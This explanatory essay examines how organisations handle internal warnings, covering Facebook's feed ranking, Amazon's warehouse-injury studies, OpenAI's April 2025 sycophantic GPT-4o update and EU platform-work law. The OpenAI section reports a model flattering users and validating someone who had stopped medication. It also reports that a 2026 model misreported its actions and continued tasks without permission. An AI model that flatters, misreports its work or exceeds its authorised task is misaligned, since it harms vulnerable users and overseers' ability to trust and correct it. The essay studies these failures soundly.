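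The dates come mostly from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist, copied before she left. Her lawyers gave redacted versions to Congress, and news organisations obtained those. In a statement quoted by Fortune, Facebook called them "a curated selection out of millions of documents". The documents can show that an employee had raised a particular problem by a certain date, but not what share of warnings the company acted on. People have little reason to leak a warning that led to a quick fix, and a worry raised only in a meeting leaves no document to leak. The first warnings may therefore have come earlier than the dates in the table.

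### Facebook's reply

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking" and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting them doesn't prove indifference. That is a fair general point, but Facebook's data later showed that the fix for the angry reaction caused no loss of activity.

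*Zuckerberg breaks silence, denies Facebook whistleblower's claims* (ABC News, 2021) reports his defence that the company made the 2018 change knowing people would spend less time on Facebook, and that advertisers do not want their adverts beside angry posts. The evidence on time spent is contradictory. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, while Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists more time in the News Feed among the benefits. Both found that the change helped the number of daily users. Zuckerberg's point about advertisers answers the charge that Facebook set out to make people angry, but the integrity team complained that the formula did so without anyone intending it.

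Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, blamed the balance of power inside the company. In remarks quoted in CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021), he said that executives had built large research teams because they believed that knowing what was wrong would lead to change, but that those teams then ran into the power of the growth and policy departments.

### Whether engagement ranking causes the harm

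Independent researchers have good evidence that ranking by engagement shows people angrier posts, although the best of it comes from Twitter. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users in February 2023. They compared the first ten posts Twitter's software chose for each user with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The political posts the software chose expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and users were less likely to say they wanted to see similar posts.

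Effects on political attitudes are harder to find. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 American election, in which researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. On Facebook those users saw fewer uncivil posts, but on both platforms they saw more political posts and more untrustworthy ones. Their dislike of the opposing party, which political scientists call *affective polarization*, did not measurably change. Facebook had weakened downstream MSI for civic posts before the experiment, so the researchers tested a milder formula than the one Facebook's staff had complained about.

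Turning off an algorithm may also fail to reverse its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to a feed with or without the algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. People who switched away from it did not move back, perhaps because they still followed the activist accounts they had found through it. Affective polarization did not change in either group.

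Researchers have had more success by changing which posts rank highly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds. People felt less angry while they used the feed with fewer such posts, but the effect on their mood did not last. Their rates of resharing and liking posts did not change significantly.

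In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 election on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 19 seconds more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences overall. Both the loss of engagement that worried Zuckerberg and the benefit therefore seem small.

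Of these research groups, only Zaman, Couto and Garimella have examined the 2018 change itself. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. In the first year after the change, the political share of those posts was 15.5% higher than a model predicted it would have been without the change, and by the fourth year it was 22.1% higher. These percentages are relative, so a 22.1% rise would take a share of 15% to about 18%. The number of political posts hardly changed, so other posts must have become scarcer. The paper counts what pages published, not what Facebook displayed, so one explanation is that pages about cooking or pets posted less once they lost their audience. An election and a pandemic also fell within those four years, and the paper presents its figures as a guide only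 to the direction of the change, not its size.

The experiments cannot test what Peretti and the Polish party described, because publishers and parties don't change their posts for a few thousand volunteers. Milli and colleagues and Stray and colleagues both acknowledge this limit, which also applied to Facebook's own tests before launch. A better test would change the formula for everyone in some countries and compare what parties posted there with what they posted elsewhere. Facebook used a different mix of MSI and video in 11 countries in 2018, so it may already have the data for this comparison.

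## Amazon's studies of warehouse injuries

Like Facebook's integrity team, the staff who studied injuries in Amazon's warehouses had plenty of data but no authority to block decisions. Their largest known study, Project Soteria, began in 2020 and linked injuries to the pace of work and to the automated discipline that enforced it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders. Amazon says the study is unsound and the report is factually wrong.

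### Writing up the slowest 5%

Amazon's software measures the *rate* of workers who scan items, which is the number of tasks they complete per hour. Pickers, who take goods out of containers that robots bring to them, told Senate staff that the company expected up to 450 items an hour. Stowers, who fill the containers, reported targets of up to 350. The software also measures the seconds between scans and adds up *idle time*, the time a workstation is inactive without a valid reason. One worker explained 48 minutes of idle time as several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes and gave a written warning for the other 34.

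In roles such as picking and packing, Amazon compares workers each week with others doing the same job in the same building. It sends automatic write-ups to the slowest 5%, and repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal, though the company told the Senate HELP Committee that this is rare. New workers are exempt for their first 160 hours. In 2020 the write-ups went only to people working at less than half the expected rate, but the committee could not determine whether that limit still applies.

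If a building has 200 pickers, the slowest 5% are ten people, and they are still the slowest if everybody speeds up by a tenth. The half-rate condition would not necessarily protect them, because Amazon bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving, so a faster team can raise the standard. Amazon denies having "fixed quotas", which is consistent with a standard that changes with the team's pace.

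The ranking also doesn't reflect why someone is slow. A worker in Pennsylvania told Senate staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour, but that months after injuring his shoulder he managed only 55. If the software wrote him up, that would be a harm the system doesn't take into account.

### What Project Soteria found

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring rates, paused automatic speed write-ups and gave workers unlimited unpaid time off. Injuries fell 40% below 2019 levels, and the company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including customer demand, staffing, the weight people lifted and their disciplinary records. The team described this as Amazon's first comprehensive analysis of what caused its injuries. The pause made the analysis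 easier, because the effect of discipline is hard to measure without a period when it is suspended.

Injuries correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the items each worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first speed write-up and more than doubled after a second or final warning. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal caused the increase.

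Some workers may also have been in pain before they were written up. A picker with a sore shoulder might slow down, get a write-up and report the injury a week later, so the write-up would predict the injury without causing it. The pause in speed write-ups is better evidence because it applied to everyone, and the team concluded that it had helped to reduce injuries. But Amazon changed its rules on monitoring and time off in the same month, and managers wrote up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety once they could no longer do so for speed. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 40% fall came from the pause.

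Flexible time off was more clearly associated with safety. For an average full-time worker, every 15 extra hours reduced the likelihood of a *reported* injury by 15%. A worker with time off available can rest a sore back at home, which may prevent an injury or only keep it out of the records. The team also warned that cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26 would raise reported injuries by 25%. The 15% figure would imply a rise of only about 16%, so the team presumably estimated the effect of unpaid time off separately.

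### What Amazon did with the recommendations

| Proposal | Amazon's response |
|---|---|
| Keep speed write-ups paused while studying them | Refused in 2020 |
| Test more flexible time off at a few sites | Refused in 2020 |
| Write up the slowest 3% instead of 5% | Adopted in October 2020, but back at 5% by September 2024 |
| Move pickers to another job for part of each shift | Pilot at one warehouse in 2021, with no record of permanent adoption |
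| Add 10 to 15 seconds between robot-carried containers | Dropped after another team's review in 2022 |

The cut to 3% is the only proposal in the table that Amazon clearly implemented across its warehouses, though the documents do not show whether Soteria was the reason. Among 1,000 eligible workers, the cut would have reduced the weekly maximum from 50 write-ups to 30.

The job-rotation pilot had the most encouraging results. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints, tendons and nerves) fell by half when pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another task. The pickers' average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. The pilot lasted three months at one warehouse, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that some of the conflict between speed and safety may be temporary. A manager who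 judged the pilot by its first few weeks would have missed that.

### How the team's own goal changed

Leaders rejected the first two proposals in favour of "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". Taken literally, this still made fewer injuries the goal, but ruled out any measure that slowed work. The team's August 2020 analysis made productivity the goal instead, and looked for ways to maximise it while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold.

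An invented set of options shows how much this matters:

| Policy | Items per hour | Injuries per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 280 | 60 |
| Longer breaks | 265 | 45 |
| Better workstations | 281 | 56 |
| More staff and higher targets | 320 | 60 |

A team trying to minimise injuries would choose longer breaks and prevent 15 injuries. If it could not slow the work, it would choose better workstations and prevent four. A team that wanted the highest speed without extra injuries would choose more staff and higher targets, which would prevent no injuries.

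In its report, the Soteria team calculated that pickers could handle 341 items an hour instead of 282 with no increase in injuries. To achieve this, Amazon would have had to fill every post, increase unpaid time off by more than 600% and issue many more write-ups, although the same report linked write-ups to injury. The plan would have used all the benefit of the extra staff and rest to make pickers 21% faster. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted it.

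This is objective drift among the reviewers. Facebook's integrity team could still report how much harm a rejected fix would have prevented, but managers cannot use an analysis that holds injuries constant to learn how many injuries a slower pace would prevent.

Amazon's leaders had a legitimate concern, because any employer has to weigh safety against output, and reviewers who ignore cost will probably lose their influence. But the team could have listed the injuries prevented and the output lost under each policy, and let the managers choose.

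### Project Elderwand's limit

Around 2021, Project Elderwand studied how many times a picker could repeat the same movement before the strain endangered the lower back. It set a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers in Amazon's robotic warehouses averaged 2,398, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. Amazon would have needed about 24% more pickers to handle the same goods within the limit.

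The project estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The number of picks would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the project seems to have assumed that risk is proportional to picks. Yet it also found that injury risk rose by only 0.7% to 0.9% for every extra 100 picks. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce risk by 3% to 4%. A manager would need to know which estimate was right before hiring a quarter more pickers.

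Amazon already had software that suggested a thirty-second break every hour. The project proposed that the software stop assigning work to anyone picking too fast until they had rested. It recommended a small trial first to look for disruption to operations, and acknowledged that the sample would be too small to show an effect on injuries.

Amazon abandoned the limit on picks after the trial and says the pilot showed it was "ineffective". Its witness in a Washington State case explained that the software could not enforce the limit, but that is not evidence about whether fewer picks would protect workers' backs. Amazon could have lowered its expected rates instead. It kept the optional breaks, although according to an internal document they had not reduced recorded musculoskeletal disorders.

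### The team that found "frailty"

In 2022 Amazon's vice-president for workplace health and safety, Heather MacDougall, asked another group, Core AI, to check Soteria's work. Core AI, which consisted of economists, engineers and scientists, found that faster workers had fewer injuries. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had almost half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that workers differ in "frailty", their intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that frailer workers also tend to be slower.

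Statisticians use "frailty" for any unmeasured difference in risk, so the word was probably less insulting than it sounds. But the explanation draws attention to the workers rather than their jobs, whereas Amazon's ergonomics handbook defines ergonomics as "fitting the task to the human". Core AI also acknowledged a simpler explanation, that people slow down once they are hurt, but could not check it because it could not follow individuals over time. It also had no data on workers' targets, and accepted that high targets might make people rush and injure themselves.

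The Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, which reproduces the company's documents, includes a better test by the same team, Core AI. It compared injuries on days when a warehouse was unexpectedly busy or quiet. A surprise rush makes strong and frail workers alike go faster, so this comparison should come closer to isolating the effect of pace. The apparent safety benefit of speed among pickers shrank by almost two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The results were consistent with anything from 0.31 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers to 0.58 more if pickers slowed by ten items an hour.

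That range is too wide to settle the argument. Elderwand's limit would have slowed the average picker by about 50 items an hour. If the effect is proportional to the slowdown, the limit could have led to anything from 1.6 fewer injuries per 100 workers to 2.9 more. For comparison, the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center put serious injuries at Amazon's warehouses at 6.6 per 100 workers. The test also counts only same-day injuries, whereas repetitive strain can build up over months.

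Another of Core AI's tables is relevant to the plan to leave more time between containers. Pickers with longer gaps had fewer injuries, but stowers with longer gaps had more. These are only correlations, and a trial could have tested whether they were causal. Core AI recommended against the trial, and Amazon cancelled it.

The company instead tested more frequent meetings about stretching, diet and safe movement. Workers in their first six months attended every two weeks rather than every four, and Amazon concluded that they had fewer recorded musculoskeletal disorders. Senate staff dismissed the meetings as superficial. The meetings may still have helped, but they didn't change the pace of work.

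### Amazon's reply and the report's limits

Amazon argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as its deliveries got faster. Between 2019 and 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that caused workers to miss at least a day fell by 75%. It says deliveries got faster because it stores products closer to customers and has removed steps, not because it pushes people harder. Software now directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. In 2023 the company acted on more than 200,000 safety reports and suggestions from staff. It also notes that the 135 people whom Senate staff interviewed were about 0.02% of its frontline workforce.

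This is a strong answer to the charge that Amazon neglects safety in general, but a weaker one to concerns about the pace of work. If faster delivery comes from shorter distances, delivery times cannot show how fast pickers are moving, so the falling injury rate does not prove that high pick rates are safe. Amazon's insistence that it never used Soteria also supports the Senate staff's main complaint.

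The company's criticism of Soteria's methods deserves more weight. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified that the study had failed to account for other possible causes, and he disputed that pausing discipline had reduced injuries. The Senate HELP Committee replies that this criticism came years later, and that leaders had rejected the 2020 proposals because of their effect on operations. Both could be right, since the study may have been flawed even if leaders rejected its proposals for another reason.

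The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the warehouses are. Senate staff calculated that the injury rate at Amazon's warehouses was nearly double the rate at other companies' warehouses every year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses, which average 1,400 workers, with others that have more than 1,000. Neither comparison can show how much of the difference comes from the pace of work.

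The Senate report has serious limits of its own. Sanders had opened the inquiry by blaming "unacceptable corporate greed", and staff from his side of the committee wrote the report. They relied heavily on workers who came forward, and those workers could describe what happened to them but not how common it was. Amazon gave the staff only eight internal documents about its studies of speed and injury, with no emails and none of Soteria's reports from before August 2020, so they had to reconstruct the first refusals from a later summary. When they found no evidence that Amazon had adopted a proposal, the evidence may have been missing from what they received, although the company had strong reason to supply it.

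### Rulings, a settlement and quota laws

Washington State cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 over repetitive movements and a fast pace of work at three warehouses. The state's Department of Labor & Industries, in *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*, called the last violation "willful" because earlier citations had made the company aware of the hazards. Investigators in that case spent three days observing more than 50 workers and found hazards in almost every task, according to a Bloomberg article reproduced by the Strategic Organizing Center.

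The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four citations in July 2024 after Amazon appealed. He found that Amazon had a robust safety programme and that the state had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. According to Amazon, he also heard evidence on Soteria's flaws and ruled that the state had not shown that the pace was hazardous. In October the state appeals board refused to review the decision, and the department said it would go to the superior court.

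The ruling matters because lawyers for both sides could question the witnesses, which did not happen in the Senate inquiry. But the ruling covered only three warehouses, and the failure to prove that their pace was dangerous does not show that it was safe.

In December 2024 Amazon settled a separate set of federal cases covering ten warehouses. It agreed to pay $145,000, and the federal safety agency, OSHA, withdrew its citations at nine of the sites. The US Department of Labor announced that Amazon must assess the risk of strain injuries each year at its facilities, test ways to reduce it and let workers raise concerns anonymously. The agreement runs until December 2026. The announcement lists job rotation among measures already in place at some sites, but mentions no limit on work rates or on write-ups over speed. The settlement left open a federal investigation in New York into whether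 Amazon hides its true injury rates.

Several states have passed laws on warehouse quotas. California's came first, in 2021, after Amazon workers said they skipped toilet breaks or risked injury to keep up, as Engadget's *Senate probe* recounts. The state fined Amazon nearly $6 million over quotas in June 2024. The first citations under Washington's law went to Safeway, which had tracked workers' toilet, meal and rest breaks to the minute to enforce its quotas. The state's labour department announced the fines, of more than $26,000, in *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025). In New York, union members have won a state investigation of their Amazon warehouse, according to the Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

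The European Union's law on platform work regulates automated management more directly than the American quota laws, which aim largely to protect breaks. Protecting breaks does not by itself limit repetition. A picker who takes every break and handles 350 items an hour still makes 3,150 picks in a shift, over 1,200 more than Elderwand's limit.

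## ChatGPT's April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update four days after the first users received it. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call *sycophancy*. Before the launch, staff whose job was to talk with the model had warned that something about it seemed wrong. Unlike Amazon's injury researchers, they had no data to support the warning.

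### How a rating changed the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Staff first train the model to imitate good answers. Then, in *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

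The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so their ratings are a flawed proxy, much like comments in Facebook's feed. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

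In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer sets out the risks, and a flattering one praises his courage. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.8. A third signal, for up-to-date information, scores both 0.6.

| Weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
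|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary 70%, thumbs 30% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Primary 70%, up-to-date 30% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Primary 40%, thumbs 30%, up-to-date 30% | 0.59 | 0.62 |

With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but the two together reverse that order. A team that tested the changes one at a time would therefore approve both. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its other changes may not have involved reward signals at all.

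In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) adds that when training uses several rewards, the model improves fastest on whichever is easiest to raise. He thinks the thumbs signal was probably too easy to raise. He also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up, since only annoyed users have an obvious reason to rate a response.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. The company's stated aim stayed the same while training moved away from it, so this was objective drift caused by a change in weights.

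### Which checks could stop a launch

OpenAI describes several checks that a new version went through at the time:

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared test sets | Evidence |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model behaves in conversation, as experienced staff judge it | Evidence |
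| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Could block |
| Evaluations of hallucination and deception | False statements and dishonest behaviour | Mostly tracked progress |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Evidence |

Models that might be the most capable yet were also tested for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of launch review.

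The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it counted thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A more flattering model would probably do well on such a test, so the good result gave OpenAI very little reason to think that the model was not flattering people.

### What the testers noticed

According to OpenAI, some expert testers said before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI considered withholding the update based only on the expert testers' concerns, but launched it.

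The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and the one that did best in A/B testing became known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users with over-the-top language. Three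 employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI admits that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the worry could have been common knowledge on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding about this version. If so, the warning was vague partly because of how it reached the decision-makers. But the employees were speaking after a public failure, when people tend to remember their doubts as clearer than they were. The testers' notes would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published them.

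OpenAI has not named the person who approved the launch, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists that person's identity among its open questions. The testers could flag problems but had no authority to block the launch.

### What a vague warning is worth

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. Lambert is more forgiving. He points out that models often feel strange to the people who build them, that it is very hard to tell exactly what is wrong, and that researchers are trained to trust what they can measure.

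How much the warning should have counted depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If 5% of updates had a serious fault, and testers felt uneasy about 80% of those and 20% of the rest, they would object to 40 faulty updates and 190 sound ones out of every 1,000. An update they objected to would then have a 17% chance of having a serious fault.

A good A/B result should lower the estimated chance of a fault only if users dislike the suspected fault. Suppose users approve of 90% of sound updates. If the fault makes the model ignore instructions, they might approve of only 30% of faulty updates, and a good result would lower the chance of a fault from 17% to 7%. If the fault is flattery, they might approve of 90% of faulty updates too, and the chance would stay at 17%. OpenAI treated the A/B result as an answer to the testers' concerns, but it was evidence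 against only some of the faults they might have had in mind.

OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so acting on every such warning would not have caused much delay. At the rates above, testers would have held up roughly one update a year, most likely without good cause. If strange-feeling models are as common as Lambert suggests, and testers object to half of the sound updates, they would hold up two or three a year, and each update they objected to would have only an 8% chance of being faulty. Managers would then probably learn to ignore the objections, as doctors ignore drug warnings.

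The harm from holding back an update also depends on how long the hold lasts. A permanent block would deprive users of gains in coding or science because of a tester's bad feeling. A short hold would give the testers time to show which answers bothered them, and colleagues time to turn those examples into a test. If the old version flattered people in 15% of suitable conversations and the new one in 30%, testing each on about 95 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm used earlier. At three minutes per conversation, one person could read them all in under ten hours. OpenAI could have used an existing method, since its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

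There is a reasonable case for launching anyway and watching closely. The launch worked as a test, because users complained immediately and OpenAI reversed the update within days. But this approach exposes hundreds of millions of people to the fault, and it works best for faults that people notice and mock, such as HH telling one user that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential".

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG because restoring an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing the withdrawn update, HH, only with GG would have meant treating GG's flattery as normal, so a launch reviewer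 also needs a fixed standard.

The April case cannot show that testers' impressions are generally reliable. It became famous because the testers were right, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they have felt uneasy about a version that then caused no trouble. The company could find out by recording every tester's verdict before launch. At five updates a year, results would accumulate very slowly, so it could also include versions with known faults, such as HH, in blind tests of new candidates.

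### Harm to users

Users reported that HH had praised absurd business plans and supported decisions to stop taking medication. Georgetown Law quotes HH's reply to a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some users may have written such messages to provoke a silly answer, but a person in real distress could have received the same reply.

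Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases are more relevant to the flattering versions that people used before and after the April update. They don't measure the harm done by the update itself, which was in use for only a few days. One of those who died, a teenager, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the update. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until August, when it released GPT-5, a less validating model.

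OpenAI could not see the scale of the problem at the time because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not signs of distress. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports the company's later estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% express suicidal intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figures show how many vulnerable people a launch can reach, not how many it harms.

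Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That may be because lonely or distressed people use chatbots more. Whatever the reason, a rise in daily use, which was one of the results in HH's favour, is poor evidence that users are doing well.

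### Whether OpenAI now blocks launches

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback. That is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but someone who depends on a chatbot may also be satisfied with it for a long time.

In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI further promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review, let some users try new versions early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good, a commitment that would have changed the April decision.

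There is good evidence that OpenAI now measures more of its models' behavior. In its own targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report. Early measurements of real use showed falls of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. For that launch, OpenAI created test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, so by October it had tests for a subject that its launch review had not covered in April. All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged independent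 verification of them.

The commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by year-end.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. OpenAI had listed deception as a blocking concern in May 2025, but its tests for deception seldom blocked anything at the time.

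OpenAI's decision to delay its latest model was easier than the one it made in April 2025. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that researchers had voiced, which sounds like the testers' warning in April 2025. But the researchers had measurements to support their concerns. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting its actions. The industry was also under pressure to slow down, and OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

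*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that Jain said OpenAI had to balance keeping a model within its instructions against "laziness". OpenAI gave up a real improvement by cancelling the release, which it had been unwilling to do when it restored GG.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had described another new kind of block, which requires a model to pass alignment evaluations before the company's own staff can use it widely. This block also relies on evaluations rather than impressions, and OpenAI introduced it because of the model's hacking ability and a security incident.

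There is no public case of OpenAI stopping a launch because testers disliked a model that had done well on every measurement. Such a case might never become public, since staff could quietly drop one candidate and launch another. Outsiders may soon be better able to check. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin examining its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If they could also read the testers' notes on each candidate, they could count how often OpenAI had delayed a launch because of a warning that no measurement supported.

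## European law on platform work

OpenAI decides for itself who checks a new model and how much their doubts count. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates some of these choices for businesses, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing services, that use software to organise people's paid work for customers. These platforms must have staff who can override the software, and may not punish them for doing so.

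About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), which draws on research by Human Rights Watch. The EU directive on platform work generally does not cover hospitals, ambulance services or ordinary warehouses, however much software they use. A directive tells governments what their laws must achieve, and it normally binds companies only once a country has passed those laws. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass them.

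### What platforms must do

A platform must oversee the decisions that its software takes or supports, such as who gets an order, how much the order pays and whose account is closed. It must have enough staff to do this, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how individual decisions affect people's working conditions and equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

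The software may still assign orders and set pay without anyone approving each decision. A person has to decide only when the platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, ends a contract or does something equally damaging. The number of decisions helps to explain the difference. If 20,000 couriers each carry 15 orders a day, the software makes 300,000 assignments daily, and nobody could check them all. If it proposes suspending 1% of the couriers each week, a small team can examine the 200 cases.

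Self-employed couriers get only some of the protection:

| Duty of the platform | Does it cover self-employed couriers? |
|---|---|
| Disclose the main factors the software uses and their relative importance | Yes |
| Have a person decide on suspensions and dismissals | Yes |
| Provide trained staff who can override decisions | Yes |
| Explain decisions and review them on request | Only some |
| Assess and prevent risks to health and safety | No |
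| Consult workers' representatives before major changes to the software | No |

The directive therefore also requires the law to presume that a courier is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the courier's work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly class one worker in five as self-employed.

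When a courier shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Although the directive also protects the platform's own oversight staff, it does not explicitly extend this rule to them. A reviewer who loses her job after overriding many suspensions may have to prove that the overrides were the reason, unless national law is more generous.

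### One courier's suspension

Suppose Sofia delivers meals in a country that has copied the directive into its law word for word. Four customers in one building report missing food. The software treats this as a sign of theft and recommends suspending her. But the entry buzzer is broken, so Sofia has been leaving the bags at the front door, where somebody takes them.

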